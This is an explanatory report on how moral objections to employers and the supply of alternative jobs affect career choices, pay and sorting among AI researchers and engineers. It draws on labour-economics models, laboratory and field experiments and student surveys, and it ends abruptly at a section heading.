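# How employer ethics and the supply of alternatives shape job choices in AI

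## Who hires AI researchers and engineers, and the terms needed to describe their choices

People who can build or study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) choose among employers much as other workers do, by comparing pay, colleagues, location and the work itself. Some also consider whether the employer does harm. For example, some engineers will not work for a company that sells to armed forces, and others will not help build systems that they think could cause a catastrophe for humanity. Each objection reduces the number of acceptable employers, and because only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, it can leave a person with very few options. Labour economists have long studied such choices in other industries, and most of the terms used to describe them come from that research.

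### The employers

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Meta competes with them for staff. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough estimates of annual pay at these companies, with most researchers earning about $1 million and a few stars more than $30 million. Much of this pay is stock. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports that stock made up nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's personnel costs in a recent quarter.

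Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes top researchers who care not only about money but also about computing power, a say in what the company builds and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about people who want to reduce the risks of AI. Its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, heavily revised in 2024) notes that insiders may have stronger models, more computing power and better information than outsiders. The chance to publish is a less consistent attraction. Some teams publish, but Epoch AI points out that top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rivals have not run, and a company has an obvious reason to keep such results private.

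A much larger and more varied group of firms applies AI in areas such as medicine and decision-support software, without trying to advance the frontier. No single salary figure would represent this group well. An engineer at one of these firms can learn machine learning by working on real products, and her influence is mostly over those products and their users.

Independent safety organisations are nonprofits that study the risks of AI from outside the companies. METR, in Berkeley, tests what AI models can do on their own and whether they can evade monitoring. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those at the top AI companies, and its 2026 advert *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* lists a range of $286,000 to $503,000. As a nonprofit, METR has no shares to offer, so the comparison applies only to base salary. METR exerts influence by publishing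 its measurements, which companies include in the documents that accompany new models and governments use in making policy. METR says its evaluations do not yet run at the scale or speed that a formal role in regulation would require. Apollo Research and Redwood Research are also independent safety organisations, and think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI do similar work on policy.

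Several governments have set up their own AI institutes. In September 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute was hiring for a team that attacks the safeguards on companies' models to find their weaknesses. According to its *Misuse Red Team* advert, most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. Nearly half of the top figure is a "technical allowance" on top of civil service base pay of £74,605, which suggests that ordinary public pay scales fall far short of what people with these skills can ask for. The advert also lists access to several frontier models before release, ample computing power, opportunities to publish and direct lines to the prime minister's office. Adverts present the employer favourably, and the institute's influence is harder to check than its pay.

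Universities traditionally give researchers the most freedom to publish and to choose their own questions. But they pay far less (Epoch AI estimates about $50,000 for postdoctoral researchers), and few can match a frontier AI company's computing power.

Defence contractors, such as Palantir and Anduril in the United States, build AI for armed forces and intelligence agencies. Their staff influence what soldiers and analysts use, but secrecy rules often limit what they can publish. Public bodies do defence work too. In 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, advertised a post in its defence and national security programme at £45,505 to £51,241, for research on protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattack. Frontier AI companies now sell to defence ministries as well, so avoiding contractors is not enough to avoid military work altogether.

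### Safety roles and capabilities roles

A person's role can matter as much as their employer. A safety role is a job, inside or outside a frontier AI company, whose main purpose is to reduce the risks of AI systems. A capabilities role is a job whose main purpose is to make AI systems more powerful.

Anthropic hires for both capabilities and safety roles. Its *Research Engineer, Pretraining* is a capabilities role that pays $350,000 to $850,000. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and the engineer's tasks include spreading that training over thousands of chips. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) is a safety role that pays $350,000 to $500,000 and involves experiments on how to understand and steer the behaviour of powerful systems. Safety roles also exist outside research. The review *Talent Constraints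 in AI Safety* (2026) covers policy, operations, grantmaking and founding new organisations alongside technical work.

Many jobs at a frontier AI company fit neither definition. Salespeople and recruiters, for example, do not make models more powerful. 80,000 Hours still groups such jobs with capabilities research, because it considers their main effect to be helping the company succeed and so speeding up progress towards more dangerous systems. It advises readers to avoid these jobs unless they trust the company's leadership a great deal.

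Even within research, the line between safety and capabilities work is disputed, and OpenAI's job postings show why it is hard to draw. The team in *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* aims to build "safer, more capable base models". The team in *Researcher, Alignment Science* publishes research on honesty and on following instructions, and also builds its successful methods into the models that OpenAI deploys. A model that does what its user asks is safer in one sense, and is also a better product.

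The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained further to give the kind they prefer. Researchers who worried about AI risk did much of the early work on it. A former OpenAI researcher argues in the 2026 essay *What just happened?* that such work advanced the frontier so much that the distinction between alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. Part of his evidence is that OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. If a safety technique can make up for a hundredfold difference in size, at least in users' judgment, it is hard to argue that it didn't improve capabilities.

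Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed the method at OpenAI, has replied that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had instead trained it to imitate good conversations. The essay's author finds this unconvincing and cites the InstructGPT result against it. 80,000 Hours takes a middle position. It guesses that much alignment research reduces risk on balance even when it speeds up the field, but concedes that people disagree sharply about which research does. The disagreement is about what other people would have built, and when, if the safety researchers had stayed away, which nobody can observe.

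Measurement does not make the distinction clear either. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' scores on common safety tests with their general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. On many of the tests, safety scores rose with both, so a company could report progress on safety after merely building a bigger model. People also disagree about which harms count. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) criticises some researchers and organisations for tending to restrict the field to catastrophic risks from future systems, which would exclude someone who works on the harm a chatbot does to its users today.

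Some researchers would rather define alignment research by motive, as work done by someone who is mainly trying to make AI safe. Motives are fairly easy to find out, since people tend to state them. But under this definition, two identical papers could be classified differently, and an engineer who trains a frontier model in order to study it would count as a safety researcher. Classifying work by the purpose of the job avoids the first problem and at least settles what to call a position. People who agree on the label can still disagree about whether the work makes anyone safer.

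### What people object to

"Ethics" covers several largely unrelated objections to an employer. The catastrophic-risk objection is that the employer is helping to build systems that could escape human control or give someone the means of mass killing. This objection applies mainly to frontier AI companies, and hardly to a firm that uses AI to read X-rays.

Objections to weapons work concern who the customer is and how the technology will be used. Some people refuse any military work, while others refuse only to work on weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Surveillance raises separate objections because the buyer may be a police force, an immigration agency or a private employer, and the people being watched may be the engineer's fellow citizens. Objections about harm to users concern the product itself, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice or one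 whose design encourages lonely people to depend on it. Finally, a person may object to how a company treats workers, including its own employees, the contractors who label its training data for low pay, and the people whose jobs its products replace.

A company can pass on one of these grounds and fail on another. In February 2026, for example, the Pentagon was demanding unrestricted use of Anthropic's technology, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Fortune (2026) reported the company's complaint that the proposed contract did almost nothing to rule out mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. For an engineer who objects to domestic surveillance, the refusal was a reason to work at Anthropic.

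A pacifist would have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same dispute. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on the US government's classified networks, and that defence agencies used them extensively. In a later statement, Anthropic said it was very proud of supporting "frontline warfighters" with work that included operational planning, and that its only concerns were the two exceptions.

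Catastrophic risk is a third basis for judging an employer, but people who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether the employer is acceptable. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in the late summer of 2026 and announced that he would join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every frontier AI company to spend too little on safety, and said explicitly that the problem was not limited to one firm. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September. He accused the two companies of caring more about beating their rivals than about safety (Broadband Breakfast, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development*, 2026). Yet Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling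 with our lives'*, reported that key staff still at Anthropic had publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

### One engineer and three offers

An acceptable employer is one that a given person is morally willing to work for, and which employers qualify differs from person to person. An invented case helps explain the remaining terms. Ruth is a machine-learning engineer with three offers: a capabilities role at a frontier AI company, a post at a safety nonprofit, and a job at a firm that makes scheduling software for hospitals. She is morally neutral about the scheduling firm. She thinks the frontier company's work is dangerous and would want an extra $250,000 a year to make up for taking part in it. She likes the nonprofit's work enough to give up $50,000 a year to do it.

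| Offer | Pay | Moral value to Ruth | Total value to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI company | $500,000 | −$250,000 | $250,000 |
| Safety nonprofit | $300,000 | +$50,000 | $350,000 |
| Scheduling firm | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |

Ruth takes the nonprofit job because the frontier company offers less than her reservation wage, the lowest pay at which she would accept a particular job. Her reservation wage for the company is $600,000, which includes $350,000 to match what the nonprofit is worth to her and $250,000 to offset her objection. Pay cannot offset some objections. If Ruth would not build weapons for any salary, she has no reservation wage for a weapons maker, and it is not an acceptable employer for her.

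Her outside option is the best alternative she has if she turns down or leaves a job. Suppose the nonprofit loses its funding and withdraws its offer. Her outside option is now the scheduling firm, so her reservation wage for the frontier job drops to $450,000 and she accepts the $500,000 offer, even though her moral views haven't changed.

A compensating differential is extra pay that makes up for an unpleasant feature of a job, or lower pay that a worker accepts for an attractive one. Ruth's figures are $250,000 and $50,000. Whether employers pay such sums depends on everyone else in the market, because a company that can find enough people who do not mind the work does not need to compensate Ruth.

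Sorting is the process by which people with different preferences end up in different jobs. When all three offers are open, Ruth chooses the nonprofit, while a classmate who thinks the danger is exaggerated chooses the frontier company.

A thin market has so few buyers or sellers that a good match may not exist at a given moment. Ruth is in a thin market if only two nonprofits need her skills and neither has a vacancy when she is looking for a job.

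Monopsony power is an employer's ability to pay less than the value of a worker's work because the worker has few good alternatives. Suppose Ruth's work is worth $400,000 a year to the nonprofit, but her next-best offer is worth only $250,000 to her. The nonprofit could then pay her a little over $200,000 and still keep her.

Stated preferences are what people say they would choose, and revealed preferences are what their actual choices show. Ruth might say in a survey that she would never work for a frontier AI company, but when the nonprofit withdrew, she went to work for one. She may still object to such work, because her choice shows only that the objection mattered less to her than the $300,000 difference in annual pay between the two jobs still open to her.

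Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a given person declined the job. If the frontier company can hire an equally good engineer within a week, Ruth's refusal does little to change what it builds, although she may still have her own reasons to refuse.

Ruth's case follows the usual order. Her objections determine which employers she finds acceptable, and her outside option depends on which of those have a vacancy. That option determines how hard she can bargain over pay and the work itself. Once she has offers, she decides whether to join. Later she decides whether to stay, perhaps after the company has changed its policies or she has come to depend on its stock. If enough people like Ruth refuse or leave, a company may raise its pay or change its conduct, or it may just hire people who do not share the objection.

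## How moral objections to an employer affect pay and who takes the job

A company that some people refuse to work for may have to pay more to fill its jobs, but only if it runs short of people who do not mind. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith attributed the "exorbitant rewards" of actors and opera singers partly to the public's low opinion of their work. He predicted that if that opinion changed, more people would apply and competition would lower the pay.

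### A model of pay and moral aversion

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, built a simple model of Smith's argument and tested it with wage data, surveys and two laboratory experiments. By "immoral work" they mean a job in a firm or industry that people generally perceive as immoral, whether or not the individual employee does anything harmful there. In their model, a worker accepts such a job if

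*w* − *c* − *θI* ≥ *u*

Here *w* is the wage, *c* is the cost to her of the effort, *I* is how immoral the job seems to people, *θ* (theta) is how strongly she dislikes doing immoral work, and *u* is the value of her outside option. Someone indifferent to the job's morality has a *θ* of zero. The product *θI* is her moral cost, the amount of money that would just offset her objection. Rearranging the terms gives her reservation wage, *u* + *c* + *θI*.

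At any given wage, the model predicts that people accept the job if their *θ* is no higher than (*w* − *c* − *u*)/*I*. If the job comes to seem more immoral, *I* rises, this threshold falls and fewer people accept, so a firm that needs the same number of staff has to raise its pay. This wage premium is a compensating differential, and it is negligible if hardly anyone minds the immorality. The model also predicts sorting, meaning that the people who take the job at the going wage are the ones who mind least.

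An example shows what determines the size of the premium. Five equally able workers each have an outside option worth 100, and their moral costs are 0, 10, 20, 40 and 80. For simplicity, the effort cost is zero. A firm needs three of the workers and pays everyone it hires the same wage.

| Worker | Moral cost | Reservation wage | Gain at a wage of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 110 | 10 |
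| C | 20 | 120 | 0 |
| D | 40 | 140 | Refuses |
| E | 80 | 180 | Refuses |

The firm must pay 120 because C won't take the job for less. If two more workers arrive who have no objection, three people will do the job for 100. The firm then pays 100 and the premium disappears, even though the views of A to E haven't changed.

The premium therefore equals the moral cost of the last worker the firm needs. How strongly the others object doesn't affect it, so the firm with five candidates would still pay 120 even if E refused the job at any wage. If the firm needed a fourth worker, though, the wage would rise to 140. Reputation affects pay only if the last worker needed cares about it. If a scandal doubles everyone's moral cost, pay rises from 120 to 140 with the original five workers but stays at 100 when the two newcomers are also available. So a company may pay no premium even though many capable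 people refuse to join it.

The example also shows who gains. A would have worked for 100 and receives 120, and he owes the extra 20 to the scruples of C, D and E. Schneider and colleagues call this a perverse case, since the people most willing to do harm profit from other people's refusal to do it. (A's gain depends on the firm paying a single wage. An employer that could bargain with each worker separately might keep the 20 for itself.)

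The model assumes that people morally object to doing the work themselves, and that this objection is equally strong whether or not refusing would prevent any harm. Someone who cared only about consequences would behave differently, and the second experiment tests which description fits better.

### Wages in Swiss industries with bad reputations

To test whether industries people consider immoral pay more, Schneider and colleagues first had to measure how immoral people think each industry is. Before looking at any wage data, they chose 20 Swiss industries, including six they expected people to condemn, such as weapons manufacture, tobacco, gambling and credit granting. They then asked 177 students to rate all 20. Because their own selection might have unintentionally favoured their hypothesis, they also asked research assistants who did not know the research question to pick 50 industries.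 A new group of 45 students rated these, as did 303 people broadly representative of German- and French-speaking Switzerland.

The wages came from the Swiss Labour Force Survey for 2010 to 2016, with about 33,000 observations for the first set of industries and 48,000 for the second. The comparison adjusted for age, gender, nationality, experience, managerial duties and location, and for the size and sales of the industry. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived immorality (a typical step between industries) went with higher hourly pay on all three measures:

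| Choice of industries | Who rated them | Extra pay per standard deviation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Students | 14.8% | 6.7% to 22.9% |
| Research assistants | Students | 7.4% | 2.0% to 12.9% |
| Research assistants | Representative sample | 9.1% | 5.3% to 13.0% |

The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size depends heavily on which industries are included. The research assistants' list replaced gambling and banking with meat processing but kept weapons, wholesale tobacco and credit, and the estimate fell by more than a third.

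None of the three figures proves that moral objections cause the higher pay, because disliked industries differ from others in ways that no survey fully records. A bank might pay well because it is profitable, and an arms factory because its work is dangerous or its site is remote. Wage data also do not show whether the people in these industries mind the work less than others would, so they cannot be used to test the prediction about sorting. Some anecdotal support comes from British American Tobacco and Philip Morris, which have both told shareholders that their image makes recruitment harder. But isolating the effect of the moral objection requires holding everything else about the job constant.

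### Two laboratory labour markets

Schneider and colleagues ran their experiment in Zurich in 2017 with 240 participants, mostly students. Each participant first played a game that measured willingness to lie. They rolled a die in private and earned more money for reporting a higher number. If another player believed a lie, that player lost money and a donation to UNICEF covered malaria treatment for one fewer child. The researchers classed 66 participants as having low moral concern because they lied for gain at least once and never lied in a way that lost them money. They classed the other 174 as having high moral concern.

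The participants then entered a labour market in groups of six. Over 15 rounds they stated the lowest pay they would accept, and automated firms hired the cheapest. The job was to advise a stranger who had to choose among ten options. Nine of the options earned the stranger a franc and paid for a malaria treatment, while the tenth earned nothing and cancelled a treatment. Advisers in the neutral markets had to recommend one of the nine good options, while those in the immoral markets had to recommend the bad one and state in writing that it would save the most children. Both jobs took the same effort, and everyone in a market could see photographs of who had taken the work.

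Neutral work soon paid about 2.90 francs, the amount expected if people cared only about money. Immoral work paid 2.58 francs more on average, and the gap widened over the rounds even though people who stayed out could see others earning the higher wage. In the immoral markets, participants with low moral concern offered to work 91 per cent of the time, against 62 per cent for those with high concern, and were 27 percentage points more likely to have a job in any given round. About a fifth of the high-concern group never offered to work, though they could have asked for as much as 50 francs. The two groups behaved alike in the neutral markets, which makes it unlikely that the low-concern group was simply keener to earn.

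Brun, Schneider and Weber (2020) entered this experiment in a public registry three years after running it, so the registration is not evidence that they settled on their measures in advance. Also, when a participant refused the immoral job, the firm sometimes failed to fill it, and one fewer stranger received bad advice. High-concern participants may therefore have stayed out either to prevent harm or to avoid causing it themselves.

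The second experiment, which the researchers did register beforehand, separates these motives. In late 2023 they recruited 354 participants and again divided them into groups of six, but this time each group had exactly four jobs to fill in each round. If too few people offered to work, a computer did the job instead, so refusing could not reduce the amount of immoral work. In the immoral version, a worker chose a false statement about gun deaths among American children for researchers to show to people in the United States. The worker also took money from a donation to Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for tighter gun laws, and gave it to the National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns against them. Only 12 per cent of the participants considered this transfer ethical. In the moral version, the worker chose the true statement and moved money the other way. A third group of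 markets offered a neutral version with no consequences.

Workers could also pay to change the transfer. In the immoral job, a worker could give up 0.20 francs of her own to cut the standard transfer to the NRA from 0.60 francs to 0.40. In the moral job, she could give up the same amount to raise the standard transfer to Everytown from 0.40 francs to 0.60. The computer always made the standard transfer.

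Someone who cares only about where the money ends up gains nothing by refusing the immoral job, since somebody or something else will do it. If she takes it, she can keep 0.20 francs with Everytown instead of the NRA, at a cost of 0.20 francs. The moral job offers her the same trade, so she should want the two jobs equally. If many people thought like her, the immoral job would pay no premium.

High-concern participants offered to do the immoral job 79 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for the low-concern group, and when they offered, they asked for 1.98 francs instead of 1.13. High-concern participants' chance of getting the job was 21.5 percentage points lower. The two groups did not differ significantly in the moral and neutral markets. The immoral job paid about 0.55 francs more than the moral one on average. The gap narrowed in the early rounds and then settled, and over the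 last five rounds the immoral job still paid 1.59 times as much. One participant asked to leave the session, giving up substantial earnings, despite knowing that this would not change the final donations. At least in this setting, people were mainly avoiding personal involvement, as assumed in the model.

The premium in francs was much smaller than in the first experiment. Under the model, this may be because employers could more often find people who did not mind. More than half of the second group had low moral concern, compared with 27.5 per cent of the first, and each market had only four jobs to fill. The experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

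The researchers had expected immoral work to attract people who would not pay to reduce the harm. Low-concern workers did make the costly choice less often than high-concern workers, at 16 per cent against 40 per cent across both jobs. Yet workers in the immoral job made it about 34 per cent of the time, twice the rate of workers in the moral job. Some of the difference may be due to income, because the immoral job paid more and its workers could better afford to give up money. When the researchers adjusted for wages, the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 10 and was no longer statistically significant. They also suggest that people who had done something they thought wrong wanted to make amends, while people in the moral job felt they had already done enough good. This is a guess made after the fact, and *Moral Accounting and Real Effort* (Feess, Sarel and Schilling, 2026) describes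 the evidence for this kind of moral balancing as mixed. Even in the immoral job, workers declined about two times in three to give up 0.20 francs to make the work less harmful.

The stakes in both experiments were tiny compared with a career. To connect the laboratory to real jobs, Schneider and colleagues had asked the first group, some days before their session, how willing they would be to work for 26 well-known organisations and in 20 industries. Participants who later lied for gain in the die game were relatively more willing to join employers that other people rated as immoral. No money depended on these answers, but they are consistent with the choices people made for money.

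### Pay at admired employers

People who want extra pay to work for an employer they despise will not necessarily accept less from one they admire. In the gun experiment, the moral job paid about the same as the neutral one, and high-concern participants were no keener on it than anyone else. There is more evidence outside the laboratory that people accept less pay from employers they admire, although the size of the discount varies a great deal.

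Frank's *What price the moral high ground?* (1996) compares two people who write advertisements, one for a product that causes serious health problems and the other for a charity. At equal pay, the charity would have too many applicants and the other employer too few, so the charity's wage should fall and the other employer's should rise. Frank tested this on a large sample of college graduates and found that people in more morally satisfying jobs earned less. Even crude measures of moral satisfaction explained more of the variation in pay than the usual measures of education and experience. Women chose such jobs more often than men did, but men who chose them took the same pay cut. The unexplained gap between men's and women's pay seemed to disappear once Frank accounted for moral satisfaction.

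Frank's comparison has the same weakness as the Swiss one. People who take satisfying jobs may differ from others in ability or ambition, and an employer might pay them less for those reasons. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, raises this objection to studies that compare nonprofits with ordinary firms. If less able workers choose the more admirable employers, wages there will be lower even if those workers couldn't have earned more elsewhere.

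Sweden's records allow a better comparison because they include tests that young men took when they enlisted for military service, which measured reasoning and traits such as persistence and emotional stability. In *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026) combined the test results with private-sector workers' earnings from 2001 to 2017. They also asked 300 people online to rate 95 sectors for environmental sustainability. Men in the fifth of sectors rated most sustainable earned 8.4 per cent less than men in other sectors who had the same occupation and similar test scores, education and experience. The gap was 12.7 per cent for occupations that exist almost everywhere, such as accountancy.

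The smallest estimate came from people who switched between the two kinds of sector, who earned about 5 per cent less in the sustainable one. Among people who never switched, the gap was nearly 10 per cent. Krueger and colleagues suggest that those who never switched may have stronger preferences, but they accept that other lasting differences could explain the larger gap.

They also checked whether green jobs make up for the lower pay in other ways. Full-time employees in sustainable sectors did not work shorter hours. Faster promotion did not close the gap either, which was still about 4 per cent after ten years with the same employer. Within industries, the firm with the best environmental rating paid about 4 per cent less than its competitors, but the difference fell to 1.6 per cent when the researchers followed the same workers over time. In years when a firm received bad publicity over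 its environmental, social or governance record, its staff earned about 1.5 per cent more. The model predicts such a rise after a scandal, although some of the money may have been bonuses for dealing with the crisis.

Two details make the Swedish result less general than it seems. Survey respondents' ratings of each sector's social responsibility had essentially no relationship with pay. This is hard to reconcile with Frank's finding, although high wages may lead people to think well of an industry, which would hide any discount. The wage gap also shrank as pay rose, from 16 per cent among the lowest earners to 3.3 per cent at the 95th percentile. The headline estimate is also lower than in an earlier version of *The sustainability wage gap*, in which Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2020) put the gap at 10 to 20 per cent and reported that it was larger for highly skilled workers.

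People tend to name bigger sacrifices in surveys. According to Stanford GSB's *MBA Graduates Want to Work for Caring and Ethical Employers*, business graduates in one survey said they would give up an average of 14 per cent of their expected income for an employer with a better reputation for ethics and social responsibility. Field experiments can show what people do when they believe a real job is at stake, and Burbano ran two in online marketplaces for short-term work.

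In Burbano's first experiment, a fictitious company offered small tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where a task rarely pays more than a dollar. Randomly selected workers received a message about the company's social responsibility before stating the pay they would accept. On average, the message lowered the pay they asked for only slightly. It had a larger effect on the best performers, who normally asked for more than other workers but gave up that difference after reading it. In the second experiment, a real start-up advertised a job on Elance, a marketplace where freelancers bid for contracts typically worth hundreds of dollars. Workers who learned about the firm's social responsibility submitted bids 44 per cent lower.

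The 44 per cent result is far out of line with the Swedish one, and there are good reasons not to apply it to salaries. A freelancer who bids low for one contract gives up a few hundred dollars at most, and may hope for repeat business. Workers may also have read the message as information about the job. In a survey after the first experiment, Burbano found signs that they took it to mean the employer was trustworthy and would treat them fairly. If so, even an entirely selfish freelancer would accept less, because a trustworthy employer is more likely to pay for the work.

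Reputation can also affect how many people apply. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2019 field experiment by Hedblom, Hickman and List, in which a firm that advertised its work as socially oriented attracted substantially more applicants. In the model, having more willing applicants means that the last person the firm needs to hire has a weaker moral objection to the work, or sees it as a moral benefit.

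Job seekers differ a good deal around these averages. For *Polarizing Corporations* (2023), Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues ran a field experiment with Brazil's largest job platform. Job seekers rated invented advertisements that varied in the employer's environmental, social and governance (ESG) practices. According to Colonnelli, their only reward was real advertisements that matched their preferences, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. A follow-up paper, *ESG Is the Most Polarizing Nonwage Amenity* (Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, 2025), reported that ESG practices divided job seekers more than any other feature of a job apart from pay. Highly educated, white and politically liberal people cared most about these practices.

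The sacrifice does not necessarily leave skilled workers worse off. Chicago Booth's *Skilled Workers Prefer Environmentally Conscious Companies* estimates that ESG practices helped match workers to productive firms, which raised wages and output. Skilled workers received an outsized share of the gains, and the wage differential widened by up to 4 per cent.

Whether an admired employer pays less may also depend on what people admire it for. *Workers as Partners* (Del Prato and Fleurbaey, 2026), a theoretical paper with no wage data, models firms that care about their staff's welfare as well as profit. In the model, such firms choose to pay more, especially where workers have few alternatives. An employer that people admire for its effect on the climate can save money on wages, but one they admire for treating its staff well is probably spending some of that saving on them.

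### Applying the results to AI jobs

No one in these samples was recruited as an AI researcher. The nearest group is the IT specialists in the Swedish data, who earned 9.8 per cent less in sustainable sectors than elsewhere. But frontier AI companies pay far more than ordinary IT departments, and the Swedish gap was smallest among high earners. There is no particular reason to expect the 3.3 per cent figure to carry over to AI, because someone who prefers a recycling firm to an oil company is weighing a different kind of harm from someone who thinks her employer might cause a catastrophe. If it did carry over, it would come to $33,000 on a package of $1 million a year, and changes in the value of the stock could easily exceed that.

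Scarce skill makes AI pay even harder to interpret. Smith attributed opera singers' earnings to the rarity of their talent and the disrepute of their profession, and both could apply to someone who trains frontier models. Anthropic's top advertised salary is much higher for its pretraining role than for its alignment role, but the two jobs require different skills, and rival companies bid heavily for people who can train the largest models. The difference therefore does not show that Anthropic is compensating people for moral objections to the work. Krueger and colleagues could at least compare men with the same test scores in the same occupation, but two job adverts do not allow a similar comparison.

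The lesson about the last worker needed does apply to AI, because it follows from logic rather than from who was in the sample. It suggests that any moral premium in AI will differ between jobs at the same company. A frontier AI company hiring a recruiter can choose from thousands of people, and enough of them will have no objection that the premium will be zero. If only a few dozen people can do a particular piece of research and the company needs most of them, it may have to pay enough to hire some who object. Scarcity then raises pay both because rivals are competing for the same people and because the company needs some of the objectors. A wage figure alone does not show how much each effect contributes.

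The closest real case from the technology industry is only an anecdote. Schneider and colleagues mention a 2019 CNBC report, based on recruiters' accounts, that Facebook had struggled to hire top talent after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained millions of users' data. The report shows that some candidates stayed away, but not that Facebook had to pay the others more.

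AI also departs from the model because people disagree about which employers are immoral. Hardly anyone joins a tobacco company to improve public health, but some people join Anthropic because they think it makes AI safer, while others refuse because they think it speeds up a dangerous race. For the first group, the moral cost is negative. Take five workers with outside options of 100 and moral costs of −30, −20, −10, 40 and 80. On average they object to the company, but it can hire three of them by paying each 90, which is less than they could get elsewhere. A frontier AI company could therefore be widely condemned and still hire at a discount, as long as enough people with the right skills admire it.

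Because of the same disagreement, taking a job in AI is weaker evidence of a person's morals than taking the job in the Zurich study. The Zurich participants knew exactly what harm the job would do, so those who took it were mostly people who minded less about doing harm. Nobody can give an AI researcher equivalent information about the risk of catastrophe. Some who accept a capabilities role may care less about the consequences, but others care a great deal and believe the danger is small, like the classmate who took the frontier job that Ruth turned down. If companies fill up with people of the second kind, their staff will be as conscientious as anyone else's but, if the pessimists are right, will tend to underestimate the risk, which a dice test of honesty would not detect.

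## What AI researchers, engineers and students say they weigh

Pay data can show what an employer had to offer the last person it hired, but not how many other people objected to the work or why. Researchers use surveys to ask people directly, but the answers depend heavily on how the question is phrased, and few surveys check those answers against what people do.

### Students' concerns and their job applications

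In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) asked 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their moral concerns and their applications to large technology companies. They then asked each person about any apparent conflict between the two.

Respondents first ranked six listed job-search considerations, plus any one they chose to add, from 1 (most important) to 7. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, followed by professional development (3.26), work-life balance (3.38), location (3.47) and workplace culture (4.09). Social and ethical concerns came last of the six, at 5.01. About 65 per cent of respondents had applied to at least one of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, as had 70 per cent of the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated.

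The researchers then asked how respondents would feel about their work being used for five purposes, such as military use or the invasion of people's privacy. They defined "slight concern" as avoiding teams directly involved in the activity, "concern" as also avoiding teams that might be indirectly involved, and "strong concern" as refusing to apply to the company at all. The table gives the answers of the final-year students and graduates, 73 to 80 of whom answered each question.

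| Issue | No concern | Would avoid some teams | Would avoid the whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | 48% | 40% | 13% |
| Exploitative working conditions | 17% | 67% | 16% |
| Harm to the environment | 21% | 69% | 9% |
| Invasion of privacy | 22% | 56% | 22% |
| Harm to mental health | 26% | 51% | 23% |

Most respondents had some concern about every issue, though the majority was slim for military use. Most of those with concerns would still have worked for the company in another department. Only one in eight respondents said that any military contract would make a company unacceptable as an employer. Among men, 58 per cent had no concern about military use, against 30 per cent of other respondents. Abdalla and colleagues suspect that teaching plays a part, since an earlier review of computing ethics syllabuses found none that covered military applications.

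The last part of the survey depended on a person's earlier answers. For example, someone who had any concern about military use and had applied to Amazon read that Amazon supplies cloud services to the American and Israeli armed forces, then said whether they had known this and whether it changed their opinion of applying. Many had known at least some of what they read, from 6 of 14 people on the environment to 10 of 12 on mental health. Overall, 55 per cent of those whose concerns conflicted with an employer's activities said they were now less likely to apply.

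The other 45 per cent were not necessarily hypocrites, because the survey defined a conflict broadly enough to include people with only a slight concern, who had said in advance that they would still apply to other teams at such a company. If they applied to Amazon and then stood by their application, they were being consistent. The 55 per cent is also a rough figure, because only 12 to 17 people answered the follow-up questions on any one issue. It also reflects only stated intentions, which people gave just after reading a list of a company's misdeeds.

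Respondents also chose the statement they thought best described the views of most job-seeking computer science graduates. On military use, 30 per cent chose "concern" or "strong concern" for themselves, but only 17 per cent chose either for their peers. Abdalla and colleagues conclude that students underestimate how much others care. The military figures are weak evidence for this because respondents described the views of most graduates instead of estimating what percentage were concerned. A student who correctly believed that 30 per cent were concerned should still have answered that most were not.

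The figures for other issues are more convincing. On mental health, 43 per cent of respondents thought most graduates had no concern at all, but only 26 per cent had none themselves. On the environment, the corresponding figures were 37 and 21 per cent. One likely reason is that concern is hard to notice in people who apply anyway. People may also keep quiet for fear of the consequences. A student who helped Abdalla and colleagues with the research asked not to be named in the paper, in case it damaged their career.

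### Reasons for applying anyway

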